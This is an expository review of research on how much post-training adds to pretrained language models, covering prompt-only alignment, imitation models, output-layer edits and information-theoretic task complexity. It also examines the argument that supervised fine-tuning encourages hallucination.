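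Lin and colleagues therefore also tried to get the same behavior without any training. Their method, URIAL, places general instructions and three carefully styled sample answers before the user's question, about 1,000 tokens in all. OpenAI's models graded the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, against 4.44 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. Llama 2 70B scored 4.74 with the prompt, against 4.67 for its chat version, but the smaller Llama 2 7B scored 4.33, below its chat version's 4.47. Three sample answers can't contain the knowledge needed for a thousand varied questions, so that knowledge must have been in the base model. Lin and colleagues concede that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

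Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested more models on an established benchmark in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, and the gap reappeared. The benchmark, MT-Bench, scores answers to a question and a follow-up. The base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 with URIAL, while GPT-4 itself scored 8.99. For Llama 3 70B the figures were 6.40 and 8.74. Most of the deficit came from the follow-ups, partly because the prompt's sample answers cover only a single exchange. When Zhao and colleagues extended the samples to two exchanges, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the official model's 7.73.

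They also found that much of URIAL's success came from its sampling settings, which always select the most likely next token and penalize repetition. With those settings and no example answers, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions, compared with 7.00 when the examples were included. This weakens the case for the prompt but supports the hypothesis, because if a base model can follow instructions with only sensible sampling settings, post-training has little left to teach it about doing so.

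Comparing a prompt with a company's finished model is also unfair because the prompt contains only three examples, while the model has had far more training. Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer comparison too, using the same high-quality examples either in the prompt or for fine-tuning. The two methods did almost equally well on first questions, but fine-tuning did clearly better on follow-ups. So a prompt can replace a small amount of fine-tuning for single questions, which is a narrower result than matching full post-training.

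### Following instructions after training on poems

To test how much of instruction tuning could be removed, Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on only the responses from LIMA's data. This training gave the model no examples of which response belongs to which request. In automatic comparisons, it still won 43.3% of the time against a model trained on the full pairs, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model, without fine-tuning, won 2.4% of the time.

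A further measurement suggests why this works. Hewitt and colleagues checked how often a model assigns a higher probability to the right response to an instruction than to a response to some other instruction. The base model did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 77.4%. The base model could already match answers to questions, but it assigned still more probability to continuations that were not answers, such as a request for a cake recipe after "Give me a recipe for tiramisu".

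Training on a single, unrelated kind of response also helped models follow general instructions. After fine-tuning on 571 poems, the model won 22.9% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model, and after fine-tuning on 1,000 school mathematics problems it won 23.7%. Both versions wrote ordinary recipes and biographies when asked. The exception was a model trained on records of chess games, which won only 2.1% of the time because it answered nearly everything with a chess game.

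Finally, Hewitt and colleagues dispensed with training and wrote three rules by hand. One makes ending the answer more likely as it gets longer, another penalizes words already used, and the last raises or lowers the probability of 15 particular tokens throughout. If r(w, x) is the total score the rules give to a next word w after the text x, the adjusted model is

p(w | x) ∝ p_base(w | x) · exp(r(w, x))

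A score of −4 divides a word's odds by about 55, regardless of the question's topic. With these rules, the base Llama 2 7B model won 24.4% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned version, ten times its rate without them. Removing any one rule cut the win rate to between 10% and 16%.

One objection is that developers increasingly put instruction data into pretraining, so the base model may already have been trained to follow instructions. Hewitt and colleagues repeated the main experiment on an early OLMo model, whose developers had not intentionally included such data, and the version trained only on responses won 43.7% of the time. Web text does contain many questions followed by answers, but the hypothesis is that models learn from such text. A very simple change to the base model does seem to be enough for basic instruction following in these two 7B models. The rules don't produce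 a good assistant, though, since Hewitt and colleagues describe all three of their printed examples as coherent but only one as really a good answer.

### Raters who mistook style for ability

Much of this evidence consists of choices between answers, made by people or models. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed that such choices can be badly misleading. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of up to 13 billion parameters on answers written by ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's, and rated roughly 70% of the imitations as equal or better.

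The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA base model wrote a list 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself, sampled a second time, wrote a list again 83% of the time. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the best imitation gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong.

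This training didn't make the models more capable. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, the 13B model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Style may explain part of the fall, since the benchmark accepts only exact matches with a reference answer, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training data is a poor fit for such benchmarks. But the models didn't improve on programming or exam questions either. Training on 6,000 questions written to resemble Natural Questions did raise the 13B model's score, to 27. It's unclear from the score whether the model learned new facts or just got practice at giving the short answers the benchmark requires.

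In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues agree with the superficial alignment hypothesis that a model's capabilities come mainly from pretraining and that a modest amount of fine-tuning adds little, though people sometimes cite the paper against the hypothesis. A model that picks up ChatGPT's manner without its knowledge is close to what the hypothesis predicts. The paper does weaken LIMA's evidence, because if raters can't tell a confident manner from a correct answer, their approval doesn't show that 1,000 examples are enough to make a capable model.

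Raghavendra and colleagues used LIMA's own data to demonstrate the problem. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems, then tested both on new problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, using the instructions from Zhou and colleagues' study, it chose the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%. On questions that require combining two facts, however, it chose the more accurate copy, which had been trained for that task, by 57% to 20%.

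### What improves after the first hundred examples

Raghavendra and colleagues then varied the amount of data, which tests the corollary directly. They fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that combine facts. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

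If b were 4, each doubling of the data would multiply accuracy by 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. Accuracy can't pass 100%, so the curve must eventually flatten, but over the range tested there was no early plateau of the kind the corollary suggests.

GPT-4o examined wrong answers from Llama 3 models and marked errors in format separately from errors in reasoning. The models had been fine-tuned on no examples, 100 examples, 1,000 examples or the full training set. Most of the improvement in format came within the first 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving up to the full training set. Someone who only glanced at the output after 100 examples would have seen well-formed solutions and might have concluded that no more training was needed.

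Raghavendra and colleagues also found that, for the 8B model on mathematics, the total number of mistakes correlates more closely with reasoning faults (r² of 0.98) than with format faults (0.93). This adds little, because they compared only four versions of the model and both figures are high. The difference in when the two kinds of fault level off is much better evidence. The researchers also repeated the mathematics test on a newer, private set of problems, in case the models had seen the original questions during pretraining, and scores rose with more data in the same way.

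This overturns the corollary for these reasoning tasks, unless "sufficiently tuned" means only that the answers look right. It doesn't show that fine-tuning created the reasoning. A defender of the hypothesis can say that the extra examples made an existing ability more reliable, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models may "learn to apply it effectively". Some of their results also suggest that pretraining matters. Models that were better at a task before fine-tuning stayed better whatever the amount of fine-tuning data, and larger models gained more from additional examples than smaller ones in the same family.

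### Changing only the output layer

Style and ability are hard to separate by reading a model's answers. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) separates them by where in the network a change takes place. A language model's main layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers h. The output layer, a matrix W, then turns h into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze the main layers of a Llama 2 base model and trained only an adjustment ΔW, so that (W + ΔW)h would give nearly the same probabilities as the chat version. They measured closeness by the KL divergence from the chat model's distribution to the adjusted one. Only the frozen layers relate one part of the text to another, so the adjustment can make the model favor different words but can't improve how the model processes the problem.

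On tests of toxic and harmful answers, this adjustment reproduced the whole of the chat model's improvement. On a test of truthfulness it recovered 78% of the gain on average, and on school mathematics 58%:

| Llama 2 model | Base | Output layer changed | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| 13B, mathematics | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |

A change of wording can raise a mathematics score because it leads the model to work differently. In one of their examples, the base model answered a problem about a bakery order by adding up the prices per dozen and ignoring the quantities. The adjusted model began with "To find the total cost", as the chat model did, and then correctly calculated the cost of each kind of pastry as $204, $160 and $330. But it gave the total as $894, while the chat model gave the correct total of $694. By Lin and colleagues' method of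 counting tokens, that last difference is only one digit in a long answer, even though it makes the answer wrong.

The same tests count against the idea that a shallow change needs only a few examples. When Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the base models on LIMA's data, the 7B model solved 5.8% of the mathematics problems, and its toxicity score rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.86. An adjustment to the output layer was enough to remove the toxic answers altogether, but training on LIMA's 1,000 examples, 13 of which are refusals, didn't produce that adjustment.

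How much these percentages mean depends on whether it is fair to define style as what the output layer can do. That definition may be too broad, since the output layer is a large matrix and Chen and colleagues trained it on the chat model's full probabilities at every token, which carry much more information than a few sample answers. It may also be too narrow, because a change deeper in the network could still bring out an ability the base model already had. For example, the base model might have added up the bakery bill correctly in one attempt out of twenty, and accuracy alone wouldn't reveal that.

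On this definition, the claim that alignment teaches only format is false for mathematics, where over two fifths of the gain required changes in the deeper layers. It holds for avoiding toxic answers, at least on the tests Chen and colleagues used. The claim that the capabilities came from pretraining is harder to test with any of these methods, because they all start from a finished base model and vary only what happens afterward. Testing it requires controlling what the model saw in pretraining.

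## Measuring how much information adaptation needs

Counting examples, comparing word choices and freezing layers all test how superficial post-training is, but their results have no common unit. In 2026, Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed bits as the unit, counting how many must be added to a model for it to reach a given score on a task.

### Task complexity

In their definition a task T consists of the possible inputs, the possible outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a scoring function S(x, y) that rates the output y for the input x. For school mathematics the inputs are word problems, and S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average result on inputs drawn from p:

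score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))], with x drawn from p

The complexity of the task at score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90% of word problems has to contain everything it needs, including enough English to understand them, so C(T_90%) is presumably very large. In the conditional version, C(T_δ | θ), the program can read a model's weights θ, which don't count toward its length. The difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task at score δ.

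The idea comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A very short program can print a million zeros, but almost certainly not the results of a million coin flips. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced the single string with a distribution of inputs and allowed imperfect scores, since getting 90% of problems right may take far less information than getting all of them right.

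The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is high but C(T_δ | θ) is low, where θ is a pretrained model and δ is a high score. This version drops Zhou and colleagues' claim that alignment teaches a format, which was half of the original hypothesis. Teaching a model a new method of reasoning would therefore also count as superficial if 500 bytes were enough to do it.

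### Prompts, examples and adapters as programs

Supporters of the hypothesis had offered three kinds of evidence, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues call the data view, the parametric view and the inference-control view. On the data view, adaptation is superficial because it needs only a few examples. On the parametric view, it is superficial because only a few of the model's weights have to change. On the inference-control view, it is superficial because a good prompt can achieve it without changing any weights.

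In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta adjusted only 200 numbers, which a fixed random projection spread over all the weights of RoBERTa, an early language model. This reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a test of recognizing paraphrases. But nobody could say whether 200 numbers held more or less information than a thousand examples or a three-example prompt.

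Vergara-Browne and colleagues made them comparable by writing each as a Python program and measuring its size. In the data version, the program contains compressed training examples, unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. In the inference-control version, it contains a compressed prompt. In the parametric version it contains an adapter, a small set of trained numbers that modifies the model. The usual kind of adapter is LoRA, short for "low-rank adaptation", which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

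W′ = W + AB

Each trained number in A and B takes 16 bits. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calculates that the smallest ordinary LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million of these numbers, which would make a program of about 6 megabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also used a LoRA variant that learns how many numbers to keep and how precisely to store them.

Text takes far fewer bits because the model itself can compress it. Arithmetic coding stores a token to which the model gives probability p in about −log₂ p bits. A token with probability one half takes one bit, and a token with probability one in a thousand takes about ten. A 300-token prompt of worked solutions takes 600 bits if its tokens average two bits each. A good pretrained model therefore shortens the program in two ways, since it needs less instruction and can also store that instruction in fewer bits.

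### What 545 bytes can do

The experiments used SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3, each taken from the end of its main pretraining stage. Without adaptation, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, roughly the size of a short paragraph of plain text) raised the 32B model's score to 72.2%.

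Most of those bits are ordinary code. The script that loads a prompt and runs the model takes 3,704 bits, and the one that fine-tunes on stored examples takes 2,832. The material that adapts the model therefore takes roughly 650 to 1,530 bits, depending on which script the program uses. The scripts are this short only because Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't count Python's libraries, including the one that runs language models. They prove that a different choice of programming language or libraries changes every task's complexity by at most a constant. That constant could easily be several thousand bits, which is negligible when comparing a program of 4,000 bits with one of 10 million but could account for the whole difference between 4,000 and 4,400.

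A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 22.63 to 34.43. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. On IFEval, which tests whether models obey checkable instructions, all three models reached their best scores with programs slightly longer than 10⁷ bits, or 1.25 megabytes. That is still far smaller than the 23.7 terabytes of data used to pretrain Olmo 3 7B.

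Higher scores required disproportionately longer programs. Raising the 32B model's GSM8K score from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program of about 151 kilobytes, some 275 times as long as the one that reached 72.2%. Much larger programs did not improve substantially on that score. The first few hundred bytes probably do something basic. A base model given only a word problem may continue with another word problem, and two worked examples are enough to get it to answer instead.

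### Random, pretrained and post-trained checkpoints

To see what each stage of training contributes, Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the search for good programs with Olmo 3 7B and SmolLM3 at three points: with random weights, after pretraining and after post-training.

With random weights, no program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best program reached 67.6%. On IFEval, the best score rose from 26.6% to 68.5%. Even a network with random weights can obey a rule like "do not use commas" by accident. The pretrained model needed a program of about 5 × 10⁶ bits to reach its best GSM8K score and 2.5 × 10⁷ bits to reach its best IFEval score. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10⁴ bits barely improved the scores, and the script can take up most of a program that short. The researchers conclude that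 pretraining makes high scores reachable and post-training makes them reachable with very short programs.

Under their own definition, though, a randomly initialized model can reach any score that a trained model can, because the program may contain a full set of trained weights, about 14 gigabytes for a 7B model. Pretraining therefore shortens the program from gigabytes to megabytes, and post-training shortens it further, to about a kilobyte.

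SmolLM3 reached its best pretrained score on GSM8K, 58.4%, only with its longest program, at 5 × 10¹⁰ bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that reaching a pretrained model's best performance can require gigabytes. But that length is almost exactly 16 bits for each of the model's 3 billion parameters, so the program is evidently a complete copy of the fine-tuned model. They put the dataset used for fine-tuning at about 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that contained the dataset and repeated the training should produce the same weights and be more than a thousand times shorter. They make the same point against another paper, which had compressed the effect of fine-tuning to one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3, that would still be 100 times the size of the dataset.

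A larger problem is that comparing program lengths before and after post-training can't distinguish bringing out an ability from teaching one. A model that learned mathematics entirely during post-training would also need only a very short program to do well afterward. The scores the pretrained model can reach are more relevant. On GSM8K, post-training raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%, and no program in the study got the pretrained model above 58.4%. Post-training may have taught the model something it needed for the higher scores, or a program that gets the pretrained model there may exist but not have been found. In a plain-language summary, Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that the pretrained model's short programs support the intuition that post-training adds little new information. That is reasonable for the scores those programs reach, but not for higher ones.

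The post-training data also included material made for these tests. SmolLM3's data contained synthetic questions based on GSM8K's training problems, and both models' data contained instructions that follow IFEval's rules. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the collapse in program length. To isolate this effect, they added translation and e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but they plot those results without discussing them.

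Midtraining also complicates the comparison, because it falls between the "pretrained" and "post-trained" checkpoints. Between those checkpoints, SmolLM3 was trained on 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training began, about 85 times as many as in post-training. In Olmo 3's midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues used a collection of 10.7 billion tokens called Dolmino Math. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model was trained on, the collection of that name and size from OLMo 2 contains GSM8K's training problems. So some of what the study attributes to post-training may have happened in midtraining.

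### What a score costs

Raghavendra and colleagues had argued against the hypothesis because accuracy kept rising as they added examples, whereas they expected it to level off quickly if the model already had the ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply by stating the claim for a specific target score. A model may need little information to reach 70% on a task but a great deal to reach 95%, so whether the task is superficial depends on the target score.

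This reply removes the contradiction but doesn't show that the critics were wrong. Accuracy rises with the number of examples and with the number of bits, and the two curves describe much the same fact. Anyone who took the hypothesis to mean that 1,000 examples are enough was still mistaken about mathematics. Both sides can now use the same graph, and any disagreement about it must concern particular scores and lengths.

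Vergara-Browne and colleagues have a stronger reply to Chen and colleagues, who had treated as superficial only what a change to the output layer can achieve. Training only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B produced programs that were longer and less accurate than the alternatives. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no reason to confine superficial changes to that layer, since a prompt can be a few hundred bits long and affects the processing in every layer.

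But the output-layer test concerns which part of the computation changes, while task complexity concerns how much information is needed to specify the change. A very small edit, such as removing a minus sign from a program, can have deep effects.

### Short programs that are hard to find

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training just 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all. Their method breaks each weight matrix into the main directions in which it acts and combines these in fixed random ways, so that each trained number slightly changes many weights throughout the network.

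The result depends heavily on the kind of training. With reinforcement learning, training 120 parameters brought the model to 95%. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 13 parameters gave 83% and 120 gave 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because SFT has to fit every detail of an example solution, including irrelevant ones such as its phrasing, while a reward depends only on whether the answer was right. Thinking Machines make the same argument using one of their own experiments, which had 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each. If each attempt yields at most one bit, the run supplies at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA has about ten times that many parameters, and in their tests on Llama 3.1 8B it did as well as training the whole model.

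Much of the difference between 76% and 91% seems to come from how the questions were asked and graded. In another table of Morris and colleagues' paper, which takes its baselines from an earlier study, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, and training 13 numbers raises it only to 91.8%. Scores rose more on harder tests. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3 to 50.1, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models to get the same result, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so none of these results measure how much a pretrained model would have to change.

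Morris and colleagues suggest as "one theory" that the knowledge was already in the weights and only the style had to change, for instance toward longer answers. The size of the edit can't establish this. The GSM8K run generated 90,000 answers to find those 13 numbers, making four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes. Task complexity doesn't include that work because it measures only the length of the finished program. An adaptation may therefore be superficial in this sense and still need far more than a few examples.

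Task complexity also ignores how long the program takes to run, which matters a great deal for reinforcement learning. A program could contain a set of problems, a way of checking answers and a training procedure, then run months of reinforcement learning before answering its first question. Its length would be the same however much the model learned. Thinking Machines estimate that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, received at most 5.3 million bits of information from its rewards, or about 660 kilobytes. The model could work out more than this by trying things, because the estimate only limits the information it got from rewards.

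Strong chess is a task of low complexity by this definition, even without a pretrained model. A program that knows only the rules can become very strong by playing against itself, and both the rules and the learning procedure are short. Yet nobody would say that a random network already knew how to play. Vergara-Browne and colleagues exclude such cases by limiting their version of the hypothesis to tasks whose complexity without a model is high. They acknowledge that they can't measure this complexity and only presume that it is high for mathematics, translation and instruction following. The presumption is sensible, since all three tasks require a lot of language, but the failure of their methods on random weights doesn't prove it.

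### How short is short?

The definition sets no threshold for a "short" program or a "high" score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose one, so they report the whole curve. The hypothesis is only that many such tasks exist, so a task that needs a program gigabytes long is not a counterexample.

An experiment also couldn't easily show that a task does need gigabytes. Task complexity is uncomputable, meaning no general procedure can find the shortest program for every task. Every length in the study is therefore an upper bound, the size of the shortest program found. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by combining stored examples with a few trained numbers, but this didn't help. They leave open whether their programs are already close to the minimum or the combination was a poor idea. A short program that reaches a given score confirms,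 for that score, the claim that adaptation needs little information, but failing to find one is only weak evidence against it.

Other researchers have looked for a measure that separates bringing out an ability from teaching one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a quantity that one can calculate from ordinary training logs. For each training example, take the model's loss when it first meets the example and subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum over all n examples is the excess description length:

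EDL = Σᵢ [ loss of the current model on example i − average test loss of the final model ]

Suppose a model encodes four examples in 6, 3, 2 and 1 bits as each first appears in training, and the finished model encodes each new example in 1 bit. The excess is 5 + 2 + 1 + 0, or 8 bits, which measures the information the model absorbed that helps with new examples. If the labels are coin flips, each takes one bit before and after training, so the excess is about zero however many of them the model memorizes. The excess depends on the training method because it describes a single training run, whereas task complexity describes the best that any program could do.

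*Bits That Count*, a paper at the same 2026 conference as Vergara-Browne and colleagues' study, applies this measure to several model families and to tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. It reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, sometimes no more than a few bits from a single example. Its controlled experiments link the difference to whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand. They test the distinction between bringing out and teaching an ability better than comparisons of finished checkpoints do, because those checkpoints differ in all the training that happened between them.

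*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters instead. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands. These counts are also upper bounds, and on their own they leave open the same question of how small a number has to be to indicate that the model already had the ability.

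Comparing a model with others can help show whether it had partly learned a behavior before finetuning. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a random fraction of a model's parameters, usually for 100 steps, and divides the resulting score by the score from training all of them. It then does the same with models of similar size that are believed to lack the behavior, and with other behaviors as controls. If the model under study picks up the behavior with far fewer trained parameters than the controls need, it had probably learned some of it already. This inference depends on the control models actually lacking the behavior, which is hard to check for a common skill like arithmetic.

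## The claim that imitation teaches a model to make things up

One popular explanation of hallucination, in which language models state made-up things as fact, is that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) encourages it when the example answers contain facts the model hasn't learned. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, made this argument in a public lecture at Berkeley on April 19, 2023, which Berkeley News released as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. Within days the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg posted a longer written version, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), in which he concluded that supervised training "teaches the model to lie" and that developers must therefore use reinforcement learning.

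### One known fact and one unknown fact

According to a report of his lecture on the technology site The Decoder, Schulman described a pretrained model as a store of facts and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers out of it. Suppose a training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already has that fact, so it learns only to report it. Another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo". If the model never picked up that fact in pretraining, it learns to answer without a basis. The person writing the examples can't tell the two cases apart, because nobody has a list of the facts the model stored in pretraining.

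The SFT loss can reward guessing. Suppose the model at first answers the Han Solo question with "I don't know" 60% of the time and names a film the other 40%, choosing *Solo* in one of every forty guesses. The right answer then has a probability of 1%, and the loss, −log 0.01, is 4.6. If training removes "I don't know" and changes nothing else, the probability of *Solo* rises to 2.5% and the loss falls to 3.7, although the model has learned nothing about the film.

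The model could also memorize the answer. Goldberg considers this harmless but not very useful, since the point of fine-tuning is to affect answers to new questions. Only the habit of naming something carries over from this example to new questions.

Leo Gao had made a similar argument in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* ("behavior cloning" is another name for imitating demonstrations). Suppose a person who knows some fact h writes the text x with probability P(x | h). A model that doesn't know h imitates such people best by averaging over the possibilities:

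P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Sampling from this is the same as picking a value of h at random, weighted by the probability the model gives it, and then writing as confidently as someone who knew h. Gao thought this was already happening in GPT-2 and GPT-3, since pretraining also teaches a model to imitate people who know things it doesn't. If so, SFT can strengthen the tendency to make things up but is not its only source.

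Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by scoring the model's own answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. Guessing at the Han Solo film scores 0.025 − 0.975 = −0.95 on average, so abstaining is better. If the model gets the *Star Wars* question right 95% of the time, answering it scores 0.9 on average. A model that can tell these cases apart will learn to answer one question and abstain on the other. Schulman thought that models could tell them apart for simple questions. He proposed using SFT to teach a model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

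The argument works only if a wrong answer earns less than an abstention. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1 and 75% for c = 3. If c is zero, any guess that might be right has a higher expected reward than abstaining, so reinforcement learning encourages guessing just as SFT does. Goldberg suggests a reward with a strong penalty for wrong answers but says this is hard to get right. He also points out that a model that never produces "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it, so some supervised training may have to come first.

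### Goldberg's other two arguments

Goldberg's post also gives two older arguments for reinforcement learning. One is that SFT penalizes any departure from the example's wording, even though many other wordings would be just as good. He finds this intuitive but says it never convinced him, since supervised training works well in practice.

Goldberg takes the argument from negative feedback more seriously. In learning theory, a careless or hostile teacher who only shows examples can mislead a learner by leaving out important ones. A learner that can propose its own answers and be told whether they are right is much harder to mislead, provided the teacher answers truthfully. Goldberg believes this is part of the reason reinforcement learning helps, but he relies mainly on the argument about unknown facts, which he says "provably holds". That claim is too strong, because the argument depends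 on how a model generalizes from an example it has no basis for, which only an experiment can settle.

Goldberg's conclusion also covers more methods than it seems to, because he counts any method that uses an external scoring function as reinforcement learning, whatever the algorithm. One reader asked whether a supervised loss on preferences might work without reinforcement learning, but Goldberg's definition would probably include such a method.

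### The objection from InstructGPT

Another reader objected that OpenAI's own results contradicted the new explanation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper that Schulman co-wrote, reported how often each kind of model made things up. The chart in OpenAI's announcement put the rate at 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the SFT models and 17.2% for InstructGPT, which had gone through RLHF, though the paper's text gives 21% for InstructGPT. By the chart's figures, SFT cut the rate by about four fifths, and RLHF then more than doubled it.

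Someone replied that the chart pools models of three sizes, and that SFT is ahead only at the largest size, by a small margin. The published version by Ouyang and colleagues does describe the results as averages over model sizes, but the rest of the reply is hard to reconcile with that. For SFT to be 9.4 points better on average while ahead at only one of the three sizes, its lead at that size would have to be at least 28 points.

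The objection has a different weakness, which is that SFT's low rate is what Goldberg would predict. The chart covers tasks such as summarization, and counts an answer as a hallucination if it adds information that wasn't in the text the user supplied. Goldberg's argument is about questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, and he expects SFT to work very well on tasks tied to a given text. The higher rate after RLHF does contradict the broader belief that RLHF reduces hallucination, though the length of the answers may account for some of the difference. When the SFT models also turned out to be the least toxic, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that these models might be writing very short or degenerate responses.

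On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that models answer from memory, the order was reversed, with InstructGPT scoring 0.413 and SFT 0.206. But TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular myths, such as the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack, and a model can learn to avoid myths while still guessing at obscure facts.

InstructGPT also had trouble expressing uncertainty at the right times, which Schulman hoped reinforcement learning would teach. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. But it offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the excessive hedging arose partly because they had told labelers to reward humility.

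Other readers doubted Schulman's view that a model's store of facts is fixed. Fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the network, so they saw no reason why it wouldn't add facts about *Solo*, as pretraining would have done.

### Sorting facts by whether the model knows them

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* The model answered questions built from Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?", with no text to consult.

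To estimate what the model knew, they put each question to it in ten different prompts, each with four sample questions and answers. For each prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, or 170 answers per question in all. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer right with every prompt | 24% |
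| Maybe known | Most likely answer right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most likely answer never right, but some random samples right | 17% |
| Unknown | No right answer in 170 | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues kept the size of the fine-tuning set fixed and varied the share of unknown facts in it. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Deleting the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 passes the model had learned every example, and the unknown ones had clearly lowered its accuracy on the held-out questions.

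The damage grew in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. If K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a fraction of the training set, then test accuracy in percent was roughly

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

with an R² of 0.86. When half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should cost about 4 points, and in the actual run accuracy fell from 43.0 to 38.8. The same pattern appeared, with a gentler slope, on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data. The worst case was a model trained on nothing but unknown facts. When the researchers stopped training early, it answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly, but once it had memorized its training set it managed only 55.8%.

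Fifty passes is a lot, and a developer who stops early can avoid most of this harm. But Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 passes because people preferred the results, even though the loss on held-out data had begun to rise after the first pass.

For this model, the experiment confirms the premise that learning unknown facts through SFT leads to more false answers. Fine-tuning did add the new facts, but it also did harm, whereas some readers had expected it only to add the facts. The result differs from the growing willingness to guess that Schulman described, which the experiment couldn't detect because the models in these runs had no examples of abstaining. Instead, the models gave wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly.

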